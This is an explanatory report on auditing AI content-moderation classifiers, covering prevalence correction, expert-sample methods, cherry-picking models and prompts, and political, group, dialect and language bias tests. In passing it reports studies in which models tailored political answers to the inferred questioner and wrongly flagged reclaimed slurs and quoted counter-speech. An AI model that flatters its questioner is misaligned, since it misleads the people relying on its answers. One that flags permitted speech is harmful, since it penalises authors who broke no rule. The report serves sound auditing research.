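If a platform knows its classifier's recall and false positive rate, it can work backwards from the share of posts flagged to the share that break the rule. The flagged posts consist of the violations the classifier catches and the permitted posts it wrongly flags:

flagged share = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging gives:

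true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The classifier in the earlier 1,000-post example flagged 12.5 percent of posts, with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10 percent, which matches the 100 violations the experts found. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

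Imprecise error rates make the corrected rate imprecise too. In that example, the false positive rate was measured on 900 permitted posts, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8 to 6.6 percent. The corrected rate would be 11.4 percent at the low end of that range and 8.0 percent at the high end. The problem is worse when violations are rare. If 1 percent of posts break the rule, this classifier flags 5.75 percent of all posts. A platform that measured the false positive rate as 6 percent instead of 5 would then calculate a negative number of violations.

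The error rates must also come from the same kind of posts as the total. Suppose the classifier's false positive rate is 12 percent for posts about immigration and 3 percent for other posts. Recall is 0.80 and the true rate is 10 percent for both. The classifier flags 18.8 percent of the immigration posts and 10.7 percent of the others. If the platform corrects both totals with a single false positive rate of 5 percent, it gets 18.4 and 7.6 percent. The correction increases a false difference from 8 points to nearly 11. With the right false positive rate for each topic, both totals come out at 10 percent.

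*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can badly distort a comparison if its errors are related to the things being compared.

### Combining model labels with an expert sample

Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference are two methods that avoid borrowing error rates from an older test. In both, a model labels every post and experts label a random sample of the same posts. The sample shows how far the model's total is off, and the platform adjusts the total by that amount:

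corrected share = model's share for all posts + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model flags 12,500 of 100,000 posts, and experts label a random sample of 1,000 from the full 100,000. In the sample, the model wrongly flagged 45 posts and missed 20 violations, so its count is 25 too high, or 2.5 percent of the sample. Subtracting that from the 12.5 percent of all posts the model flagged gives an estimated violation rate of 10 percent.

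Design-based supervised learning applies the adjustment to individual posts, so that researchers can use the results in further analysis. Each post in this example had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so each error in the sample stands for 100 errors. A sampled post that the model wrongly flagged gets 1 − 100, or −99, and a sampled violation that it missed gets 0 + 100, or 100. Every other post keeps the model's label. The values for single posts are meaningless, but they add up to 10,000 violations. Researchers can also use them to compare groups if the sample contains enough posts from each.

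Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, explain that the method remains valid however biased the model is, as long as the researchers know each post's chance of being selected for expert labeling and no post's chance is close to zero. Experts can therefore label a larger share of the risky posts, with weights to compensate. But a platform can't use posts that users appealed, because it doesn't know how likely each post was to be appealed.

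The expert sample could also produce an estimate without the model, so the model's labels are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise. For 1,000 expert labels and a classifier with the error rates used above, the approximate 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, are:

| | 10% of posts break the rule | 1% of posts break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |
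| Model labels with the full correction | ±1.6 | ±1.4 |
| Model labels with the best weight | ±1.4 | ±0.6 |

When 10 percent of posts break the rule, the 100,000 model labels improve the estimate's precision about as much as another 400 expert labels would. When 1 percent do, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model, because the model's many false positives add more noise than information. Some versions of these methods estimate how much weight to give the model. The best weight is about 0.6 when 10 percent of posts break the rule and about 0.14 when 1 percent do. With the lower weight, the model's labels don't make the estimate worse, but they improve it very little.

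These methods correct the total but don't change the decisions on individual posts. In the example, about 4,500 people would still have had a permitted post flagged. Any bias in the experts' labels also carries over into the corrected total, because the methods treat those labels as correct.

For posts with no settled answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 8 percent of posts clearly break a rule and another 5 percent could reasonably be judged either way, the true rate is between 8 and 13 percent. They use disagreement between models to estimate how many posts are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have reviewed. A wide range is less convenient than a single figure, but its width shows how much of the total depends on interpretation.

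### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Different models and prompts produce different totals, so someone who wants a particular result can try combinations until one produces it. Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking". The term also covers cases where honest researchers reach a wrong conclusion because of the model or prompt they chose.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from earlier research, including hate speech, political ideology and misinformation. For each task, they ran 18 models with five to seven reasonable prompts, which gave at least 90 combinations. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether tweets mentioning Trump are more likely to describe content moderation as a problem. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels.

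Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4 percent of cases. Where the labels showed a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. A determined person could therefore get almost any result without using an obviously unreasonable prompt. Restricting the choice to the seven best models helped, but at least one combination still produced a false difference in 69.7 percent of cases.

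The error rate for a combination chosen at random was 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. These rates give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, so they are not the share of published studies that are wrong. They also probably overstate the models' faults, because the human labels came from limited samples. A result just short of significance with human labels and just past it with a model's labels counted as an error, even though the two were almost the same. But the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the tasks easier than real moderation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

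The risk of wrong conclusions ranged from as low as 5 percent for detecting humour to above 65 percent, with some models, for identifying political ideology or the way a text frames an issue. Even a model with an F1 score of 96 percent, on a task about whether tweets were relevant to a topic, led to wrong conclusions 16 percent of the time.

A platform has similar freedom when it reports how much hate speech it hosts. Staff can produce a misleading figure without intending to if they keep adjusting the prompt while the figure looks too high and stop when it looks reasonable. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before they see the results and report every combination they try, and platforms could do the same.

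A random expert sample also makes manipulation harder, because the correction pulls every model's total towards the same expert labels. But Baumann and colleagues found that while correction reduced false findings to the expected rate, it also raised the share of real differences that the tests missed by up to 60 percentage points. In many cases, using 100 human labels and no model gave the best protection against false findings. Yang advises using a sample of 600 to 1,000 or more expert labels for correction, because with fewer the reduction in bias isn't worth the loss of precision.

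## Testing whether labels depend on political side

A classifier can agree with experts as often as another expert would and still wrongly flag one political side's posts more often than the other's. The strongest test for this changes only the party named in a statement and checks whether the label changes. A less controlled but more realistic test compares the classifier's error rates on similar posts from the left and the right. The weakest test uses a persona prompt, which tells the model to judge as a person with particular politics, and measures how much its labels change.

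### Opinions and labels

Much of the research on political bias in language models has tested the opinions they express rather than the labels they assign. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that gave models political questionnaires or statements from voting-advice websites. Most of these studies found that models leaned left, especially on polarised topics, though some models leaned right on particular issues. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which prompted six models for their associations with political parties, found partisan bias in more than 91 percent of each model's answers.

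A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models survey questions while varying what the prompt revealed about the questioner. When the questioner changed from a progressive Democrat to a conservative Republican, every model's answers moved away from Democrats' answers and toward Republicans'. Describing the questioner as a progressive made little difference, because the answers were already close to those of Democrats.

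A model's answers to political questions don't establish how it labels posts. A model whose answers favour higher taxes may still apply a harassment rule evenly to people on both sides of the tax debate, and one whose answers are balanced may still rate insults to one party as more serious than insults to the other.

### Swapping the party

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on human coders. They took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and made five versions of each, one without a party and four that named different parties. One version read "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Two OpenAI models and two Llama models then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Compared with the version that named no party, the chance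 of each label changed by these percentage points:

| Party named | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The name of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller negative effect. Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had affected the human coders' labels. The models also used party names more rigidly than people did. When GPT-4o had labelled a statement neutral, adding the Social Democrats' name changed 18 percent of the labels to positive and none to negative, whereas people changed their labels about equally often in each direction. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, so a platform can't assume that adding such an instruction to the prompt is enough.

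Using the party's name can be reasonable when a statement is ambiguous. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be friendly or hostile, and the speaker's party is a clue to which. The experiment shows that models use the party to interpret unclear statements, which is different from punishing a party. "Negative" also described a position on immigration here, not a broken rule. But a moderation model that used party in the same way might treat a vague remark as hateful from a far-right politician and harmless from a Green. The effect also depends on the subject. On 200 other statements, mostly about less divisive issues, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties.

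In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles. They had seven models, working in six languages, judge how favourable each sentence was to the person named. The name should make no difference, because a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is equally favourable whoever X is. They left out sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical.

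The models gave more positive labels to politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to politicians from the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and they were stronger in larger models. When the researchers replaced the real names with invented ones that suggested the same gender, age and country, the political differences largely disappeared. The small remaining differences seemed to arise because the models gave more positive labels to women's names and more negative ones to Russian and other non-Western names. This is good evidence that the labels depended on what the models had learned about the politicians. A platform could hide names before it classifies a post, but it would lose context that some rules depend on.

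Neither experiment asked models to find harmful posts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, did. They took 5,000 comments from news sites that people had judged non-toxic and put a short introduction before each one, using the template "In a discussion about *something*, *someone* commented". The wording suggested Democrats, Republicans or nothing political. Compared with the neutral introduction, each party's introduction added this many false positives:

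| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| Republicans | 8 | 58 | 53 |

All three models flagged more harmless comments when the introduction suggested Republicans. The difference between the parties was less than one percentage point for each model, and only eight comments for GPT-4 Turbo. Even so, a difference like GPT-3.5 Turbo's would add about 7,800 wrongful flags for every million harmless posts.

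Swapping a statement's speaker can give misleading results if the new speaker would be unlikely to say it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent when no source was named to 0 percent when the source was "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, so the drop may reflect the mismatch between speaker and opinion as much as the speaker's nationality. A platform should therefore include in its tests statements that supporters of either party could plausibly make, such as "Anyone who votes for the other lot is an idiot."

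When only the party changes, any consistent change in the labels must come from the party. The test uses the model exactly as the platform does, without a persona. It can detect an effect without expert labels, and experts are needed only to decide which of two conflicting labels is right. If the classifier also sees the author's biography, as in the Meta sample prompt that Liu and colleagues published, the platform should swap parties there too.

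Most political posts reveal the author's side through their topic, their slang and the people they attack, rather than by naming a party. Tam's work on a Llama model suggests that models can detect partisanship from such clues. A classifier could therefore pass every test that swaps party names and still be unfair to real posts.

### Comparing error rates on matched posts

To find out how a classifier treats real posts, a platform can have experts label posts from both sides under its written policy and compare the classifier's errors. Suppose it collects 1,000 posts from each side, and each set contains 100 violations:

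| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 100 |
| Violations flagged (recall of 80%) | 80 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 45 | 90 |
| All posts flagged | 125 | 170 |
| Share of posts flagged | 12.5% | 17% |

The two sides break the rule equally often, and the classifier catches their violations equally well, but it flags twice as many permitted posts from side B as from side A. Comparing the share of all posts flagged on each side understates this gap, because both shares include the 80 correct flags. Overall accuracy, which is 91 percent across all 2,000 posts, does not show the gap at all.

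The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in false positive rates runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 posts from each side instead of 1,000, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points, and the platform couldn't tell whether the rates differed.

The test should also compare recall between the two sides. If side B had a higher false positive rate and higher recall, the classifier would be holding its posts to a stricter standard. If side B had a higher false positive rate but lower recall, the classifier would be worse at judging its posts, perhaps because they contain slang it handles poorly. Changing the threshold could help in the first case but not in the second, where it would reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

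Posts from the two sides also need to be comparable. One side's permitted posts may be harder to judge because they contain more swearing or quote more slurs to criticise them. The platform can match posts on topic, length, strength of language and type of target. People who don't see the classifier's output should decide which side each post belongs to.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which studied non-political groups, found that much of the gap in a model's error rates came from differences between the sentences it was tested on. The model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of non-hateful statements about Black people, but no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 7.8.

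Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 news outlets' home pages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with expert ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. To keep the groups equal in size, they drew 40 outlets for each combination of political orientation and expert rating, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. All three models wrongly called reliable outlets unreliable substantially more often when the outlets leaned right than when they were centrist or leaned left.

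This result suggests a default lean against right-leaning outlets, but it has other possible explanations. NewsGuard's experts consider factors such as corrections policies, which a home page may not show, and the researchers did not give the models NewsGuard's criteria. If reliable right-leaning outlets tend to have more sensational home pages, a model judging by style would misjudge them more often, even with no information about their politics. The smallest group also had only 40 outlets, and resampling them 10,000 times adds no information about that group.

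Comparing error rates shows how a classifier without a persona labels real posts, including those that never name a party, but it doesn't show why the errors differ. The comparison also depends on the reference labels, so if the experts are too lenient towards one side, a fair classifier will appear biased against it.

### Giving the model a persona

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested six models, three of which could also judge images. They had each model answer the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented characters. The test has 62 questions and places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they picked 400 characters with extreme positions, then had the model play each one while labelling the same set of hateful and harmless material.

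Personas changed average accuracy on text by no more than 1.3 percentage points, though one small image model's accuracy fell from 64 to 57 percent. But personas did change how strict the models were. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7 percent of 10,000 statements when playing characters from the libertarian left, and 31.5 percent when playing characters from the authoritarian right. The stricter characters caught more hate speech but also flagged more harmless statements, so their accuracy was about the same.

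Personas had a larger effect on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The models flagged these shares of the posts aimed at left-wingers and right-wingers:

| Model | Attacks on left-wingers: left persona | Attacks on left-wingers: right persona | Attacks on right-wingers: left persona | Attacks on right-wingers: right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
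| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.4% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.2% | 41.4% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

With the two larger models, each persona judged attacks on its own side more harshly than the opposing persona did. The smallest model was stricter when given a left persona, whichever side was attacked. The fair comparison is between two personas judging the same posts. Llama 3.1 70B with a left persona flagged slightly more attacks on right-wingers than on left-wingers, but the two groups were attacked in different posts, and some may have been more obviously hateful.

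Because all these posts were supposed to be hateful, the figures measure only recall. They don't show whether a partisan persona would also flag fair criticism of its own side. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) goes further than the data when it says the models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. It also quotes the project's leader, Gianluca Demartini, on an "underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives". The experiment supports that for models instructed to play partisans, but it doesn't show which way, if any, the same models lean without a persona.

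The study's characters came from opposite corners of a political questionnaire, yet the share of general text that the models flagged differed by at most about five percentage points between characters. This is another reason to distinguish opinions from labels, since large differences in political answers can accompany small differences in labels, at least when the material isn't about politics.

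An earlier study by the same group, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found that a persona's politics had little influence on whether a model called content hateful, even when the researchers emphasised the persona's ideology. It tested only one model, on hateful images. The later study also found modest effects on general hateful content, and large ones mainly for attacks on political groups. The apparent conflict between the studies therefore has more to do with which content they tested than with how personas affect labels.

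A model that ignores its persona is not necessarily neutral, since it may apply a strict standard of its own. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), models judged political tweets in three languages while playing four political characters. The small model Gemma 3 4B strongly tended to label tweets offensive whichever character and language it was using, even when the character was supposed to play down offensiveness.

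### Safety training and political personas

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that models with more safety training classified hate speech, both explicit and implied, more accurately than "uncensored" models, which some developers release with little safety training. On the study's strict measure of accuracy, the models with more safety training scored 69.0 percent and the uncensored models 64.1 percent. Political personas also swayed the uncensored models more. The study tested an argument that supporters of uncensored models sometimes make, that these models are more objective because nobody has taught them which opinions to avoid.

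The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7 percent for the aligned models and 64.1 percent for the others, a gap of 14.6 points. In the published version, the figure for the other models is the same, but the gap is only 4.9 points. The models also differ in ways other than safety training, so the published version attributes the results to the models as their developers deploy them, not to safety training alone.

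A model that resists personas is useful to a platform that wants one standard for everyone, because a stray political cue in the prompt is less likely to change a label. But the preprint described safety training as "a strong ideological anchor", which could hold a model to a biased position as well as a fair one. To check for bias, the platform would still have to compare the model's error rates without a persona.

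Both kinds of model had trouble with irony, which is common in political posts. A user who repeats a bigoted claim to ridicule it could have the post removed. The models were also overconfident, and their stated certainty poorly predicted whether they were right. A platform that sent human reviewers only the posts labeled with low certainty would miss many of the errors. Accuracy also varied widely depending on which group a post attacked.

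Persona tests are most useful when a platform plans to put a role in its prompt, such as "You moderate a forum for conservatives", or lets communities write their own instructions. They show how much such instructions can change the labels and which posts they affect most. They can't measure a model's default political lean when the prompt assigns no role.

### The evidence on default lean

In several studies, models without a persona were harsher towards the right. Wang and colleagues' models wrongly flagged more comments with a Republican introduction, Elbouanani and colleagues' gave right-wing politicians worse labels, and Loru and colleagues' were harder on right-leaning outlets. Kotte found that three small models understated opposition to abortion. This may be part of the same pattern, although labelling an abortion opponent's tweet as neutral softens the position instead of penalising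 it.

In the immigration experiment, however, party names shifted labels in both directions, roughly as the parties' reputations would predict. On less divisive subjects, they had no systematic effect. These results don't fit a simple lean to the left.

A comparison of human and model labels for news articles also found that models exaggerated the effect of tone in both political directions. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 articles labelled left, centre or right by experts at the website AllSides, and by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. It estimated how much an article's tone towards a person or topic affected its label. Articles that were more positive about Donald Trump or the Republican Party received labels further to the right, while those more positive about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare received labels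 further to the left. The experts' labels showed these effects too, but the effects were roughly two to three times as large for the models without extra training.

When the topic was Trump, a standard increase in positive tone moved the experts' labels to the right by 0.043 on a scale where left is 0 and right is 2. It moved Llama's labels by 0.106, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.045 after Chatterjee trained that model on the experts' labels. Accuracy did not predict how much a model exaggerated the effect, and Llama exaggerated it more than the untrained GPT-4o-mini despite being more accurate. On some other topics, positive tone moved different labellers' labels in opposite directions.

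These estimates rest on Llama's own measurement of each article's tone, which nobody checked against human judgement, and Chatterjee did not control for which outlet published an article. If the finding holds, a platform that used such a model to identify partisan news for downranking might treat a balanced article as partisan because it was favourable to one politician, which could hurt either side, depending on the news.

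The studies also disagree about whether better models are less biased. Elbouanani and colleagues found stronger political differences in larger models. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected by party, but its mistakes were more closely associated with politics than the other models' were. A more capable model makes fewer errors, which limits how many can affect one side, but it is also better at associating people and parties with their political positions.

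On balance, these studies suggest that models without a persona have tended to judge right-wing people and outlets somewhat more harshly, and none found a general lean against the left. But the studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and none gave the models a platform's full written policy. Wang and colleagues asked only whether a comment was toxic, and Loru and colleagues did not define "reliable". A current model with a detailed rule might lean less, not at all, or the other way, so a platform can't infer its classifier's bias from the literature.

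### When one side gets flagged more

Suppose a platform knows only that its classifier flags 12.5 percent of side A's posts and 17 percent of side B's. In the earlier example, the classifier caused the gap by wrongly flagging more of side B's permitted posts. But exactly the same shares could come from a classifier that treats the sides equally:

| | Side A | Side B, biased classifier | Side B, more violations |
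|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per 1,000 posts | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 | 128 |
| Wrongful flags | 45 | 90 | 42 |
| Share flagged | 12.5% | 17% | 17% |

The flagged shares do not show whether the 17 percent reflects censorship, as Side B's supporters could claim, or bad behaviour, as the platform could claim.

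The rule may also be partisan. Suppose it forbids calling immigrants "invaders" but allows calling business owners "parasites", and side B mostly uses the first insult while side A mostly uses the second. Experts who apply the rule correctly might find 160 violations on side B and 100 on side A, and a perfectly accurate classifier would reproduce the difference. To detect this, the platform can have experts label the same posts again under a version of the rule that treats comparable insults alike. If they find 160 violations on each side, the difference came from which insults the original rule forbade.

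The three explanations predict different results:

| | Violations found under the current rule | Error rates on matched posts | Swapping only the party | Violations found under an even-handed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal rule-breaking | Differ | Similar | Labels stay the same | Still differ |
| Partisan rule | Differ | Similar | Labels stay the same, unless the rule names a party | Difference shrinks |
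| Biased model | May be equal | Differ | Labels may change | May be equal |

More than one explanation can be true. A platform could have a partisan rule and a classifier that worsens its effect. The even-handed version of the rule also requires a judgement about which insults are comparable. Some people would argue that immigrants need more protection than business owners, and labels can't settle whether they are right. The test can only show how much of the gap depends on the choice of rule.

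To run these comparisons, the platform needs a random sample of each side's posts, drawn before any are removed and including posts the classifier did not flag. Reviewing only flagged posts can make an even-handed classifier look biased. In the example where side B breaks the rule more often and the classifier is even-handed, 75 percent of the flags on side B's posts are correct, compared with 64 percent for side A. A reviewer might mistake that gap for bias against side A.

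To check whether the expert annotators' politics affect the result, the platform can calculate error rates separately using conservative and liberal annotators' labels. If the classifier wrongly flags side B more often under both sets of labels, the annotators' politics are an unlikely explanation. If it does so under only one set, the platform needs to find out whether the two groups interpret the rule differently before attributing the disparity to the model.

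## Testing whether labels depend on group, dialect or language

A classifier that treats both parties alike may still treat women, Black users or Arabic speakers worse than other people. A wrongful flag hurts the post's author and a missed violation hurts the people the post attacks, so a platform needs to compare both kinds of error across the groups that posts are about and across the dialects or languages they are written in.

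### Changing only the group

In a template test, researchers fill the gap in a sentence such as "All ___ are great people" with the names of different groups and compare the classifier's scores. Any consistent difference must come from the name, as in tests that swap party names.

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran this test on seven systems with about 1.3 million generated sentences. Four were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The others were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, an older tool that scores text for toxicity. About 960,000 of the sentences were hostile. Each combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a phrase such as "are a plague on society", and most ended with a call to action, ranging from protest to extermination. The groups included Muslims, women,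 veterans, rich people and Nazis, and some were named with slurs. The remaining sentences were positive or neutral.

The systems scored the same hostile sentences very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service and 0.51 for Perspective. The size of the disagreement also depended on the group:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.97 | 0.94 |
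| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Perspective API | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Across all seven systems, hostile sentences received an average score of 0.82 when they named a sexual orientation and 0.79 when they named a race, but 0.56 for levels of education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Some of these gaps may be correct, because many hate-speech policies protect religion but not political opinion. A platform with such a policy would want hostile sentences about "woke people" to score lower than those about Christians.

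The general-purpose models also gave a yes-or-no answer, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" varied by group. The two moderation services each seemed to use the same cut-off for every group, about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI, but a single cut-off doesn't treat groups equally if their scores already differ. The wording of the prompt mattered much less than the choice of model. Each model's answers were consistent across the ten prompts Fasching and Lelkes tried, with an alpha above 0.9.

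The systems also disagreed sharply about slurs in positive sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude scored these sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude's scores fit a policy that bans the words themselves, while OpenAI's fit one that bans attacks. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03. A platform that forbids praise of hate groups would prefer Mistral's score, but might object that it seems to have depended more on the group's name than on what the sentence said.

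These results show that the systems are inconsistent, but not which of them is right, because nobody labelled the hostile sentences individually. For example, the design treats "Some rich people are too sensitive" as hostile, though a low score for it is reasonable. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the scores with people's judgements. The scores also measure different things, since the moderation services return a level of confidence and the general-purpose models rated severity from 1 to 10.

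Generated sentences also lack much of what makes moderation hard. They have no author, audience or earlier message, and no coded language or new slang. These were all in English, too.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* avoids one of these problems by using sentences whose labels people had checked. It took 421 templates from HateCheck, a public set of short test sentences, and made a version of each for seven groups. The four models, all from Chinese developers and tested in September 2026, each had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95 percent. Yet Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash did so 4.4 points more often. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hate speech, but described the version about women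 as personal dislike of one individual. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A platform that used Hy4 to measure hate speech would undercount hatred of women, and the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the error.

A template test covers only the words it swaps. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that Google's had extremely high false positive rates on text about Muslims. But putting the word "Muslim" into otherwise identical sentences did not raise its scores much. Related words such as "Islam", which the template test did not include, probably caused the false positives.

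### Speech that resembles abuse

Some people use abusive words without abusing anyone. Members of a group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves with affection or pride. People engaged in counter-speech quote hateful remarks to answer them, and people who report abuse often repeat what the abuser said.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing the n-word, the homophobic f-word or the b-word. Members of the groups concerned had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly every system and was never higher than 0.04. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service were more accurate than labeling every post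 "reclaimed" would have been. Both needed extra definitions in the prompt to do so. WildGuard, a model built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group when they answered, but Chance and Chang's description of the models' task does not include this assumption. The annotators also disagreed so much about the n-word (an alpha of 0.06) that the majority label was an unreliable standard. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

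The author's identity changes which posts people would report. Chance and colleagues asked the same annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers about outsiders, so it in effect scored group members' posts as if outsiders had written them.

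Current models still make mistakes with quotation. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations often mentioned that the words were quoted, but it penalised them anyway. The error rate was similar whichever group the quoted hate was about, but groups that receive more abuse have more of it to quote, so they could still be wrongly flagged more often. In a related example from Forster and colleagues' *Qualitative analysis*, a post accused someone of having worked with neo-Nazis, and Grok labelled it hateful towards Jews, apparently because it mentioned neo-Nazis.

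Both human reviewers and software have silenced users who described encounters with racism, according to earlier research cited by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that irony causes similar problems. A test set should include enough permitted posts of each kind to calculate a separate false positive rate, because a small number of them will barely affect the overall rate.

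### Dialect

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that African American English was associated with toxicity labels in common hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that annotators in the study were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels. A separate 2019 study found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

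Those classifiers learned directly from the biased labels, whereas an LLM classifier may never have been trained on them, so a platform can't use the old figures to judge how a current model behaves. There is much less recent evidence. *Lost in Moderation* examined a sample of the commercial services' false positives and attributed between 1 and 7 percent of them to dialect, depending on the service. In the Sciences Po project, Claude and Grok both labelled offensive a post that swore about taking out knotless braids. The student annotators took the author to be a Black person joking at their own expense and labelled the post normal. Such examples show that the mistake still happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

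A platform can measure dialect bias by having speakers of African American English write each permitted post in both that dialect and standard English, then checking that the meaning and tone match. If the classifier flags the African American English versions more often, dialect is the likely reason. Rewritten posts may sound unnatural, so comparing real posts from each group of speakers would complement this test.

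### Language

Meta's staff have complained that its systems work badly outside English, and tests on public data suggest that this is a wider problem. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online-safety company, tested five open systems on HateCheck and its counterparts in ten other languages, which native speakers wrote or checked. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate speech with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or explicit insults. The two strongest systems made these errors:

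| Language | Harmless flagged: Qwen3Guard 8B | Harmless flagged: PolyGuard | Hateful missed: Qwen3Guard 8B | Hateful missed: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 61% | 9% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 65% | 16% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 69% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 57% | 77% | 40% |

Both systems could hardly tell hateful Hindi sentences from harmless ones. Looking only at false positives would hide this, because both systems had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence, either system would rank them correctly about 54 percent of the time in Hindi, compared with 84 and 87 percent in English. Changing the threshold can't fix that. Native Hindi speakers had a balanced accuracy of 92 percent on the same sentences. Both systems were built to screen requests to chatbots, however, so a model designed for social media might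 do better.

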